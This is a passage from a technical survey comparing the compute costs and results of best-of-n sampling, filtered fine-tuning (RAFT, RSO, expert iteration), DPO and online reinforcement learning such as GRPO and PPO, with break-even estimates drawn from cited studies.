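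Differences in training compute can shift the break-even point just as much. One pass of offline DPO over 60,000 stored pairs breaks even with best-of-n after about 15,500 prompts. If a team made five GRPO tuning runs of the same size before the final one, the break-even count for GRPO would rise sixfold, to about 650,000, while best-of-n needs almost no tuning. GRPO and best-of-n both need a reward model, so the compute for training it cancels out when comparing them, but DPO doesn't need one.

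On a lightly loaded machine, best-of-n can take less time than expected from these FLOP counts, because the 16 candidates share each read of the weights. On a busy machine, the candidates displace other users' requests. The user also has to wait for the slowest candidate to finish before seeing any text.

### How many samples one trained sample is worth

The n in the break-even formula should be the exchange rate, which is the smallest n at which best-of-n sampling from the starting model does as well as one sample from the trained model. The break-even count does not measure quality, so a different n would give a misleading comparison. Using n = 16, for example, underestimates the compute needed to match the trained model if best-of-16 is still worse than one of its responses, and overestimates it if four samples would be enough.

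Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured it for image generation. The starting model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the trained model was a public checkpoint trained online with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. The training reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the requested objects, counts, colors and positions. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new test prompts in the same style, 258 with unfamiliar combinations of objects the detector could recognize and 140 with objects it couldn't.

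Bhatnagar used an off-the-shelf vision-language model with 8 billion parameters as the selector. The model answered one yes-or-no question about whether each image showed what the prompt asked for, and the image with the highest probability of "yes" was selected. Two other models, a vision-language model and one built on an object detector, then evaluated the selected image, which counted as correct only if it passed both. Bhatnagar fixed the selector, the budget of 16 images and the main test before generating any test images.

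| How the system produced the image | Correct |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one image | 41.2% |
| Starting model, best of 16 | 58.8% |
| Starting model, best of 32 | 60.3% |
| Trained model, one image | 68.0% |
| Starting model, best of 16 with a perfect selector | 75.6% |
| Trained model, best of 16 | 77.8% |

With a perfect selector, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, the exchange rate was 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). With the real selector, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points below a single image from the trained model, and even 32 images didn't close the gap. So the starting model could usually draw a correct image, but the selector often missed it. Sampling also added almost ten points to the trained model's score.

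Best-of-16 performed very differently depending on whether the prompt asked for a position, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. On the 79 prompts that did, human judges found it 36.7 points behind a single image from the trained model. On the other 319 it was 2.2 points ahead, which is within the margin of error. A second check with newly generated images gave almost the same split. When a person looked through the starting model's images one by one, three were enough to match one image from the trained model on prompts without a position. On position prompts, eight images included a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. The overall number of starting-model images needed to match one from the trained model therefore depends heavily on how many position prompts the test contains.

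Training didn't help on every type of prompt. When prompts asked for specific numbers of two kinds of object, people judged 36.7% of best-of-16 outputs correct, compared with 18.3% of the trained model's. The model's training on counting covered only one kind of object at a time, which may explain its lower score, although Bhatnagar didn't test this.

Sampling more from the starting model did not solve every prompt that the trained model could solve. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved three that the trained model didn't. With 1,024 attempts per prompt, the starting model solved ten of those 20.

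### Judges that favor one side

The two automatic judges disagreed. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind according to the detector alone, but 2.0 points ahead according to the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar then had people label the images without knowing which model had made them, and best-of-16 was behind by 5.5 points in the first check and 6.5 in the second.

The human labels also showed how each judge erred. The detector, which resembles the reward used to train the model, passed 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images selected by best-of-16. The vision-language judge passed 35% of the wrong images from best-of-16 and 19% of those from the trained model. It resembles the selector, so it tended to miss the same mistakes. A study that used only one of these judges would have misreported the gap.

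If a preference study uses a language model judge that is similar to the reward model, the judge may favor both best-of-n and training over an untrained baseline, and may favor one more than the other. The safest check is to have people compare the responses that best-of-n selected, because a judge that is accurate on random responses can still be wrong about selected ones.

### What the image study cost, and what carries over

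On an A100 GPU, one image took 1.75 seconds from either model, and the selector added 0.04 seconds. Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt, 16.4 times as long as one image from the trained model. The trained model therefore saves 1,000 GPU-hours over about 134,000 prompts. According to the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, training took about 2,000 hours on similar GPUs, so it takes about 267,000 prompts to save as much compute as training used. A newer training method reached the same benchmark score in about 90 hours on faster H100 GPUs. Bhatnagar counts each of these as three A100 hours and estimates that this method would need about 36,000 prompts.

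Stopping candidates early could cut sampling time nearly in half. Pausing all 16 images at step 16 of 40, scoring previews and finishing the best two gave 59.0% correct images in 53% of the time. This would raise the break-even count to about 270,000 prompts per 1,000 GPU-hours. But Bhatnagar identified that setting only after seeing the test results. The setting chosen in advance, which stopped at step 8 and finished one image, lost 1.2 points on the 87 development prompts and 7.2 on the test prompts. A larger selector, with 38 billion parameters, improved the results while adding only 8% to the compute. In human evaluation, its choices scored 2.3 points below the trained model, although part of the improvement may have been luck.

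These break-even counts compare training with a worse alternative, since best-of-16 never fully matched the trained model. A second task, generating images that contain a given text, allows a comparison at equal quality. A program that reads text from images was a good selector, and the starting model needed 5.6 samples per prompt to match a model trained on that program's reward. At six images per prompt, the break-even count would be about 410,000 prompts per 1,000 GPU-hours, if reading the text takes negligible time. This estimate relies on a single automatic judge.

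These numbers should not be applied to a preference-trained language model, because the reward was checkable and the test prompts used the same templates as the training prompts. Preferences don't clearly divide responses into right and wrong, so the exchange rate would have to be the n at which judges prefer the best-of-n response as often as the trained model's. The relative compute for selection also differs. Selecting an image took about 2% of the time needed to generate it, while scoring a response with a reward model as large as the policy takes as many FLOPs as generating it.

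The study's design does carry over to preference comparisons, which can measure an exchange rate between sampling and training, use different models for selecting and judging, fix n in advance, and report results by type of prompt. A team whose users mostly send prompts that the starting model handles well might need only a few samples, even if training does better on average across a benchmark.

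### An estimate of a million samples

In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that best-of-n sampling would need about a million candidates to match the benefit of training, far more than the 10² to 10³ they cite from earlier work on mathematics. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write SVG code, which describes an image as a set of shapes. The reward was the similarity between the rendered image and its caption, measured by SigLIP, an image-and-text model. They compared best-of-n scores for checkpoints saved between steps 30 and 900, using step 30 as the baseline, and found that the later checkpoints' advantage shrank as n grew. They based their estimate on straight lines fitted to these differences, which reached zero between 10⁶ and 10⁸ samples.

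Both checkpoints draw n samples at every point on these curves, so the lines meet where a million samples from the early checkpoint would equal a million from the later one. Bhatnagar's exchange rate is instead the number of early samples needed to match a single later sample, which can't be more than a million and is probably far fewer. The image study shows how large the difference can be. With a perfect selector, 7.5 images from the starting model matched one from the trained model, but when both models drew 32 images, the trained model still led by 11.8 points.

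The extrapolation is also fragile because a small change in slope can move such a distant crossing by a factor of ten or more. SigLIP was used to compute the reward, select the images and evaluate them, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the selected images would look better to people. The baseline had already trained for 30 steps, so the original model might need even more samples. The result is reasonable evidence that more sampling closes the gap slowly on this task, but it doesn't provide a break-even count for a service that would return one response from the trained model.

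### Why exchange rates differ

How often the starting model succeeds matters most when the selector is good. If each sample is correct with probability p, a perfect selector finds a correct one among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Matching a trained model that succeeds with probability q therefore takes

$$n=\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With an imperfect selector, there may be no n that is large enough. Suppose the selector accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, and returns one of the accepted responses at random. With enough samples some response will almost always pass, but the share of accepted responses that are correct doesn't change.

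| Starting model's success rate | Samples needed to reach 90%, perfect selector | Highest success rate at any n, imperfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 95% |
| 10% | 22 | 68% |
| 1% | 230 | 16% |

The same selector is excellent on easy prompts and almost useless on the hardest ones, where the few wrong responses it accepts outnumber the correct ones. Going from 16 to 32 samples added only 1.5 points in the image study, which fits this pattern. Reward models for preferences have a similar problem, though their errors vary in degree. As n grows, the selected response is increasingly likely to be one whose score is too high.

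Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested beam search and power sampling, which use no outside selector and favor responses to which the model assigns high probability. On relatively easy mathematics problems, both methods improved two 3-billion-parameter models, sometimes about as much as reinforcement learning did. On competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, both did worse than ordinary sampling, while reinforcement learning with a correctness reward improved the model consistently. These results suggest that the model's own probabilities are a poor basis for selecting responses to problems it rarely solves, which is where training has the most to add. The experiments didn't test best-of-n with a reward model.

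### How two influential papers compared sampling with training

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-n with PPO in *WebGPT*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser by imitating human demonstrations. They then applied best-of-64 and PPO separately to the 175-billion-parameter imitation model, using the same reward model for both. People preferred best-of-64's answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time; for PPO, the figure was 58%. By the reward model's scores, best-of-64 could have won up to 98% of the time. Much of what the reward model scored as improvement may therefore not have mattered to people, though disagreement among them could also explain part of the gap.

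This comparison didn't account for the compute used in sampling or in training PPO. Best-of-64 made 64 attempts to answer each question, compared with one for PPO. Nakano and colleagues list this extra sampling compute as one possible reason for best-of-64's lead. Another is specific to browsing, since with 64 attempts the model can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which information was useful.

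Nakano and colleagues counted inference compute when choosing n. For a fixed budget per question, they traded the number of samples against model size and found that sampling was efficient only up to a point. Their main models used best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion. They also noted that PPO provided some benefit when inference compute was more limited, which is when a compute-matched comparison would have favored PPO most. Adding best-of-n to the PPO model gave little improvement over best-of-n alone, unlike in the image study. They suggest that PPO had made the answers less varied, and that both methods were exploiting flaws in the same reward model.

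In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-n as a baseline and called it computationally impractical, but they compared only win rates and didn't account for the compute used for sampling. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, and raising n above 128 didn't improve best-of-n further.

Including the missing compute strengthens that result. With a reward model as large as the policy, best-of-128 takes 512NT per served prompt, 256 times as much as one response from the DPO model. One pass of DPO training over the dataset's 170,000 pairs takes about 2.7 million NT, so DPO would use less total compute than best-of-128 after roughly 5,300 prompts. Counting the compute to train the reward model on the same pairs lowers that number to about 1,300.

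The comparison is weaker evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model on this task, so they used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO. But best-of-n beat PPO in *WebGPT* and lost to online training in the image study, so matching best-of-n on dialogue isn't good evidence of matching a well-tuned PPO run.

### Training the policy to imitate best-of-n

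A team that likes the results of best-of-n can pay for them once. Best-of-n distillation trains the policy to produce, in a single sample, the kind of response that best-of-n would select. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, begin with the distribution derived above:

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y)\approx n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,u(y)^{n-1}$$

The best-of-n distribution has the same form as the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, π_ref·exp(r/β), with r = log u and β = 1/(n − 1), where u is the fraction of the starting model's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-16 is therefore what a perfect optimizer would reach with this rank-based reward and β = 1/15. The reward is about −4.6 for a response at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and 0 at the top, so it penalizes bad responses much more than it favors excellent ones over good ones. Sessa and colleagues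 conjecture that this makes the policy less likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

BOND combines two kinds of training. The policy imitates responses selected by best-of-n, which encourages it to cover the whole target distribution. It is also rewarded for the estimated quantile of its own responses, which concentrates it on responses that are likely under the target. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two brought the policy close to the target by both measures, while imitation alone produced clearly lower-ranked responses.

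Most of the compute goes to estimating the quantiles. In that experiment, Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples per prompt for this. If all 16 were newly generated and the reward model were as large as the policy, generating and scoring them would take 64NT, as much as serving one prompt with best-of-16. A response from the policy, its score, a reference pass and two updates would bring the total to 82NT per prompt. One training pass over 60,000 prompts would then save compute overall after about 79,000 served prompts, if one pass were enough to match best-of-16. Because the starting model doesn't change, later passes could reuse the 16 samples and would take only 18NT per prompt.

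For large n, Sessa and colleagues distill in stages. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4, and M such rounds give best-of-2ᴹ. Ten rounds correspond to best-of-1,024, which would take 4,096NT per prompt to serve directly. Each round compares responses with those of a recent copy of the policy, called the anchor, so the system needs fresh samples whenever the anchor changes. The equivalence assumes that every round reproduces its target exactly, and too many rounds lead to the same overoptimization as too large an n.

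Sessa and colleagues report that their method balanced reward and KL better than standard reinforcement learning algorithms on Gemma models, but this doesn't establish an advantage at equal compute. Several other groups have developed their own versions, including Faster WIND, which is cited in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) and aims to speed up the iterative form. Iterative distillation keeps sampling from a changing policy, so its compute should be counted the same way as that of GRPO or online DPO.

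## Fine-tuning on filtered samples against online reinforcement learning

Filtered fine-tuning is the simplest way to distill best-of-n into the policy. Training on the selected responses takes little compute, so total compute depends mainly on how many samples the policy generates for each one kept.

### What an accepted response costs

If each sample passes the filter with probability p, the policy needs about 1/p samples for every response it keeps. With a reward model as large as the policy, generating and scoring a sample takes 4NT, and training on an accepted one takes 6NT:

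$$\text{compute per accepted response}=\frac{4NT}{p}+6NT$$

At p = 0.05, the policy draws 20 samples per accepted response, which takes 80NT for sampling and scoring plus 6NT for training. At p = 0.4, it draws 2.5 samples, which takes 10NT plus the same 6NT for training, so the total falls from 86NT to 16NT.

This is why refreshing the sampler, meaning sampling from the newly trained policy instead of the starting one, can reduce total compute. Suppose a team wants 60,000 accepted responses and the starting model's acceptance rate is 0.05. Collecting them all in one round and training on them takes 5.2 million NT, more than three quarters of the GRPO run in the 8-billion-parameter example. If the team instead trains on the first 10,000 and collects the other 50,000 from the new policy, whose acceptance rate is 0.4, the whole job takes 1.7 million NT. Even a rise to 0.1 would save almost 40%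 of the one-round total. Refreshing adds almost no arithmetic, though copying the new weights to the generating machines takes some time.

Refreshing saves compute only when the filter applies a fixed standard, such as a correct answer or a minimum score. If the filter always keeps the best of eight responses, each kept response takes 38NT of compute however good the policy becomes, so refreshing improves the responses without saving compute.

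An average acceptance rate can also lead to a large underestimate of the compute needed. If half the prompts have a rate of 0.79 and half a rate of 0.01, the average is 0.4, but getting one accepted response to every prompt takes about 200NT per prompt for sampling and scoring, not 10NT. One large round with 64 samples per prompt collects about 50 acceptable responses to each easy prompt and none to half of the hard ones. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) uses a schedule that adapts the number of samples during training instead of keeping it fixed. The schedule also improved PPO and GRPO, so a study that uses it only for the filtering method would favor filtering.

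*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares large and small sampling rounds in expert iteration, a form of filtered fine-tuning that alternates between sampling solutions to the whole training set and training on the correct ones. On grade-school mathematics problems, cutting the samples per question from 96 to 4 meant more rounds but far fewer samples in total, and final accuracy was a few percentage points lower.

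More data from the same weak sampler may not help. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on its own solutions to programming problems. It solved 0.90% of test problems at the first attempt before training, 0.84% after training on 1,000 solutions, and 0.66% after training on 6,000. The share it solved within 50 attempts rose, from 7.1% to 8.6%. These differences may be noise at such low success rates, but there is no sign that the extra 5,000 solutions improved first attempts.

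### RAFT and statistical rejection sampling

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats filtered fine-tuning in rounds, drawing new samples from the updated policy each time. In each round, the policy generates n responses to each prompt in a batch and is then trained on the highest-scoring ones. When a verifier scores the responses, RAFT usually keeps all the correct ones.

Taking the top response trusts the reward model completely. Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, adds some randomness to the choice:

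1. Train a reward model on human preferences. Theirs reads two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better.
2. Sample 64 candidates per prompt from the starting policy.
3. Compare each candidate with one randomly chosen baseline response, and convert the estimated probability into a score r.
4. Accept a candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among candidates not yet accepted. Remove the accepted ones, update r_max and repeat until eight are accepted.
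5. Form four pairs from the eight, have the reward model label the better response in each, and train on the pairs with the DPO loss or a similar one.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose β = 0.5. At that value, the rule always accepts the best remaining candidate, and it accepts a candidate scoring 0.5 lower 37% of the time and one scoring 2 lower about 2% of the time. As β approaches zero, the rule selects the top eight candidates, and as β grows, it selects at random. With enough candidates, the accepted responses follow the distribution that maximizes the KL-regularized objective, so RSO trains on approximate samples from the optimal policy. It is still an offline method because it samples only once, from the starting model.

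### Testing RSO's claim of a minor extra cost

For each prompt, RSO runs the policy 64 times and the reward model 67 times, with 63 of the reward model runs used for comparisons with the baseline and four to label the pairs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call this extra computation minor compared with policy training, and report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time.

The claim is false when compute is measured in FLOPs. The policy had 770 million parameters and the reward model 11 billion, about 14 times as many. Generating 64 candidates takes 128NT FLOPs, where N is the policy's parameter count. Each comparison reads two responses and takes about 57NT, so 67 comparisons take about 3,830NT. One DPO pass over the eight selected responses takes 64NT. Sampling and ranking together therefore take about 62 times as much compute as one training pass, and the policy would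 need more than 500 passes to bring their share of the total below 10%.

This count ignores prompt tokens. When prompts are much longer than the responses, as in the paper's task of summarizing Reddit posts, the ratio falls to about 30, because the prompt is processed only once for both responses in a comparison. That would still require some 270 training passes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter policy. When the policy and reward model are the same size and prompts are short, the extra work equals about six training passes, which is still not minor.

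The reported time can still be accurate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues note that sampling and ranking can run on many machines at once over the whole dataset, while training has to proceed batch by batch, and that the reward model outputs only one token per comparison. This explains why sampling and ranking take little elapsed time, but the machines still have to do the computation.

The next table combines the paper's inference counts with its results for the smaller policy. The win rates are against reference texts, as judged by the large language model PaLM 2-L.

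| Method | Responses sampled | Reward-model comparisons | Compute before training | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on human pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO loss on 8 sampled responses | 8 | 7 | about 420NT | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| RAFT, one round | 64 | 63 | about 3,730NT | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| RSO | 64 | 67 | about 3,960NT | 71.9% | 41.0% |

On dialogue, most of the improvement over offline DPO came from sampling and ranking eight responses. Going from eight responses to 64 took more than nine times the compute and added 2.8 points on summaries and 1.4 on dialogue. Human raters saw a larger benefit. When they chose the best of three summaries, they picked RSO's 48% of the time, offline DPO's 21% and the eight-sample version's 10%.

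The experiments had no PPO baseline, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues say they lacked the expertise to run one. RSO's results therefore support the claim that it improves on other offline methods, but not that it matches online training.

### Three comparisons with online training

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) compares the running time of iterative supervised training on the best of four samples with that of several online algorithms, using two GPUs and a dataset of dialogues labeled for helpfulness. Iterative supervised training took 11.79 minutes per batch of rollouts, 8% less than GRPO (12.85 minutes) and 16% less than PPO (14.10 minutes).

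The timings can't show which method gives more quality per minute, because He and colleagues never scored iterative supervised training and PPO on the same task. PPO's responses beat the starting model's 80.6% of the time on helpfulness. Iterative supervised training appears only in a separate experiment on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, with a different starting model and reward model. GRPO was in that experiment too:

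| Method | MT-Bench score, out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.33 | – |
| Iterative supervised training | 8.38 | 49.8% |
| GRPO | 8.43 | 50.5% |
| DAR | 8.54 | 54.2% |

The first two training methods finished close together mainly because neither improved much on the starting model. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because GRPO barely worked in this test, and filtering might not match it where GRPO works well.

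The batch size and number of passes over the prompts were the same, so the number of rollouts was roughly equal. Iterative supervised training made one update per batch, while the standard setting was four. Excluding scoring, four responses to a prompt take 14NT of compute with filtering and 48NT with GRPO and a reference model, more than three times as much. The times differ by only 9%, as one would expect if generation and scoring take up most of each batch. He and colleagues list the settings they searched for the online algorithms, but none for iterative supervised training.

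*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test, using mathematics problems whose answers a program checks. RAFT and GRPO both sampled four responses to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration. The paper also tests RAFT++, which adds PPO's clipped probability ratios to correct for policy changes while it reuses a batch. The scores are average accuracies on three benchmarks.

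| Method | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, including its batch size and learning rate. Plain RAFT matched PPO on the Qwen model, but PPO scored almost four points below GRPO. RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama, differences small enough to be noise.

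Xiong and colleagues gave RAFT and GRPO the same number of rollouts per iteration but didn't match or report total compute. If half the answers are correct and neither method uses a reference model, RAFT++ takes about 24NT per prompt and GRPO 40NT, so at equal compute RAFT++ could run for about two thirds more iterations. It's doubtful that the extra iterations would help, because RAFT++ learned faster at first but slowed sharply after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. An equal-compute comparison would favor filtering at a small compute budget and probably GRPO at a large one.

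The older comparison by Havrilla and colleagues is often cited as evidence that simple filtering is enough. They trained Llama 2 models on grade-school mathematics, starting with models already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Expert iteration reached 48.5% with 7 billion parameters and 53% with 13 billion, while the best PPO runs reached 46% and 51%. Without that initial fine-tuning, PPO led by one point on the same problems, but expert iteration led by at least 14 points on a second set, SVAMP.

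In the runs that started from worked solutions, PPO and expert iteration used different numbers of rollouts and updates. PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 rollouts, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory use slowed its generation and forced smaller batches. PPO made four training passes over each rollout with low-rank adapters, so each rollout took about 22NT FLOPs and the run about 1.3 million NT. Generating 600,000 samples for expert iteration takes 1.2 million NT before any training. Expert iteration therefore probably used more compute than PPO, but far less than ten times as much.

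With only four samples per question and no worked solutions to start from, expert iteration needed about as many rollouts as PPO. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither algorithm explored far beyond what the model had already learned in pretraining, which would explain why PPO's more sophisticated update gained so little. They also warned against applying the result to human preferences, where earlier studies had found PPO ahead. They suggested that PPO's KL penalty and clipping, which expert iteration lacks, protect against flaws in a learned reward model.

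### Sampling from a smaller model

A model other than the policy can generate the responses to be filtered. If a program checks the answers, generating one correct solution takes 2N_gT/p_g FLOPs, where N_g is the size of the generating model and p_g is its success rate. A 9-billion-parameter model therefore uses less compute per correct solution than a 27-billion-parameter model if its success rate is more than a third as high.

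Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested this with the Gemma 2 models of those two sizes. Using equal sampling compute, they drew 30 solutions per competition-style problem from the small model and 10 from the large one, and kept those with correct final answers. The small model solved 6% more of the problems and produced more than twice as many distinct correct solutions per problem. However, in a human check, the share of solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning was seven percentage points higher for the small model.

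They then trained three models on each dataset for the same number of steps. The small model's data gave better results for all three, with relative gains of 5.8% for a separate 7-billion-parameter model, 2% for the small model itself and 4.3% for the large one. The large model's data was better when the generators were compared at equal sample counts, as in earlier work, with one solution per problem from each.

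The result depends on having the correct answers, which provide a free and reliable filter. Without them, the large Gemma model's data was slightly better, whether the researchers used every solution or had a language model judge them. The researchers also compared Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, matching them by price because their sizes are secret. The cheaper model's data was still better, including on open-ended instructions, which are closer to preference optimization, but results on programming were mixed. None of the experiments included online reinforcement learning.

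A learned reward model also reduces the advantage of sampling from the smaller generator. If a 27-billion-parameter reward model has to score every sample, generating and scoring a response from the 9-billion-parameter generator takes two thirds as much compute as for the larger generator, rather than one third. The same compute budget then yields 1.5 times as many samples instead of three times as many.

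Later studies support the idea that a stronger generator need not produce better training data, but they suggest that the cause is how well the data suits the student, not how many samples a budget buys. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (2024) found almost no correlation between a model's ability to solve problems and the value of the data it generates. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), small students learned more from small teachers, and larger students learned more from large ones. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models with 235 and 671 billion parameters were often worse teachers than one with 32 billion. It also found that a weak teacher could fail with a stronger student, which limits Bansal and colleagues' result for training the large model on the small one's solutions. Neither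 of the last two studies held sampling compute equal, so they don't test the effect of drawing more samples from the same budget.

*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) counts FLOPs. Generators from the student's own family worked better than stronger models from outside it, and used 63% to 77% less compute to produce the data. The paper proposes that they worked better because their text is closer to what the student would generate.

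*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a weaker teacher's reasoning can perform about as well as online reinforcement learning with much less training compute. A full comparison would also count the compute used to generate the teacher's solutions.

### What the discarded responses are worth

A filter gives rejected responses a weight of zero, so the policy never learns what to avoid. The system has already spent 4NT on each response by the time the filter rejects it. Training on it as well would take another 6NT, or 10NT with a reference pass and recomputed log-probabilities. That compute could instead go toward more accepted responses, each of which takes 86NT to find and train on at an acceptance rate of 0.05. At that rate, a rejected response that takes 10NT to train on is worth using if it improves the policy at least about an eighth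 as much as an accepted one. The threshold rises to almost two thirds at an acceptance rate of 0.4.

Low acceptance rates therefore seem to favor learning from failures, but with a verifier, failures are also least informative at those rates. At an acceptance rate of 0.05, about two thirds of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, and these groups provide no learning signal for GRPO.

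Xiong and colleagues found that training on prompts with only wrong answers can do harm. They used Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. On the Llama model it scored 24.2%, below even plain RAFT. Removing the prompts with only wrong answers gave the largest improvement of any change they tested. Also removing prompts with only correct answers brought the score to 28.5%, level with GRPO. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation added little.

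Wrong answers were useful when the same prompt also had correct ones. RAFT++ quickly lost entropy, which means that the policy concentrated on a few ways of answering and stopped finding new ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute its slowdown after iteration 100 to this drop in entropy, and credit the wrong answers with keeping GRPO's responses varied. But raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 solved part of the problem without using wrong answers. It kept RAFT++'s entropy steadier and improved its later training on the Llama model.

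Two other experiments suggest that filtering down to a single response can discard useful correct answers along with the wrong ones. Havrilla and colleagues tried keeping only the best responses within PPO. Sampling eight responses and training on one took eight times as long as sampling one, and most such settings lowered accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues kept one correct solution per problem instead of all of them, every model they trained did worse.

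When responses are filtered by preference, training on the top-ranked one may help only a little. In *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model generated five responses per instruction and an 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. Training on the best of five instead of a single random sample raised the average score on two chat benchmarks by 0.2 points for one student model and 0.7 for another, but took about five times the compute, including generation, scoring and one training pass. Training on the worst of five lowered the scores by 1.7 and 1.6 points, so the reward model was better at identifying responses to avoid than responses to imitate.

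DAR, the method He and colleagues propose, trains on all four responses to a prompt instead of filtering them, and gives each a weight that rises exponentially with its score. Before clipping and a correction for distance from the starting model, a HelpSteer2 response one standard deviation above average gets about 55 times the weight of one equally far below. DAR's AlpacaEval win rate was 4.4 points higher than that of iterative supervised training, and in the timing test it took 6% longer per batch. Every weight is positive, so the gain doesn't come from directly training the model to make bad responses less likely. It could come from the additional responses, from the correction or from making four updates per batch instead of one.

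Learning from a bad response takes the least compute when it is paired with a good one. With eight samples per prompt, DPO on one pair takes only 10NT more compute than supervised training on the best sample. In the RSO experiments, the DPO loss on pairs from eight samples beat RAFT's best of 64 by 15 points on both tasks, with about a ninth of the sampling and scoring compute. With the pairs, the policy also learned from eight responses per prompt instead of one, so the contrast between good and bad may account for only part of the gap.

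## Offline and iterative DPO against online training

Offline, iterative and online DPO can all use the same loss, so comparing them tests the value of fresh samples without changing the algorithm. Generating and scoring fresh samples takes compute that an offline team can use for something else.

### What each side can do with the same compute

In the 8-billion-parameter example, one GRPO pass takes as much compute as seven passes of offline DPO. With that compute, an offline team could train on seven times as many different pairs or train a policy with seven times as many parameters. Better data can matter more than a better algorithm. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Excluding two datasets that badly lowered its safety scores, the model's average over six groups of benchmarks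 ranged from 56.2 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data gained only 0.7 points on average. The training budget doesn't count pretraining the larger policy or serving it, and serving each token takes seven times as much compute.

The argument for online training is that stored pairs go out of date. Early in training, the policy might write the rejected response in a pair. Once it has stopped writing such responses, making them even less likely changes little that a user would see. The policy may also have picked up new faults that appear in none of the stored pairs. Fresh samples contain those faults, so each online update corrects the policy's current behavior. Tang and colleagues' comparison at equal KL supports this argument but didn't hold compute equal.

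In online DPO, generating a new pair and updating on it takes 24NT with two candidates per prompt and 48NT with eight. Another update on a stored pair takes 12NT if the team has also stored the reference model's outputs. Reusing an old pair therefore uses compute better if it improves the policy at least half as much as a new pair would, or at least a quarter as much when each new pair needs eight candidates.

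Offline DPO uses less compute than online DPO only when a team makes several passes over its preference pairs or gets existing pairs from someone else. A team that samples its own pairs from the starting model and goes through them once does as much generation, scoring and training as it would with online DPO.

### DPO and PPO on the same preference data

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on five of their datasets. Both methods started from Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and used the same labeled pairs, at most 60,908 per dataset. PPO trained its reward model on those pairs and generated its rollouts from the same prompts. PPO had the higher average on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. It was 2.9 points better on programming and 2.3 points better on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness.

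Ivison and colleagues say that PPO takes significantly more compute than DPO, but they didn't measure the difference. The difference in FLOPs may be small. Their DPO runs made three passes over the data, which takes 48NT per pair. Training a reward model once on each pair takes 12NT, and PPO with one rollout and one update per prompt takes 22NT, for a total of 34NT. A single pass of PPO would therefore use fewer FLOPs than DPO, although it would take longer because generation is slow. A second pass would bring the total to 56NT, which is more than DPO.

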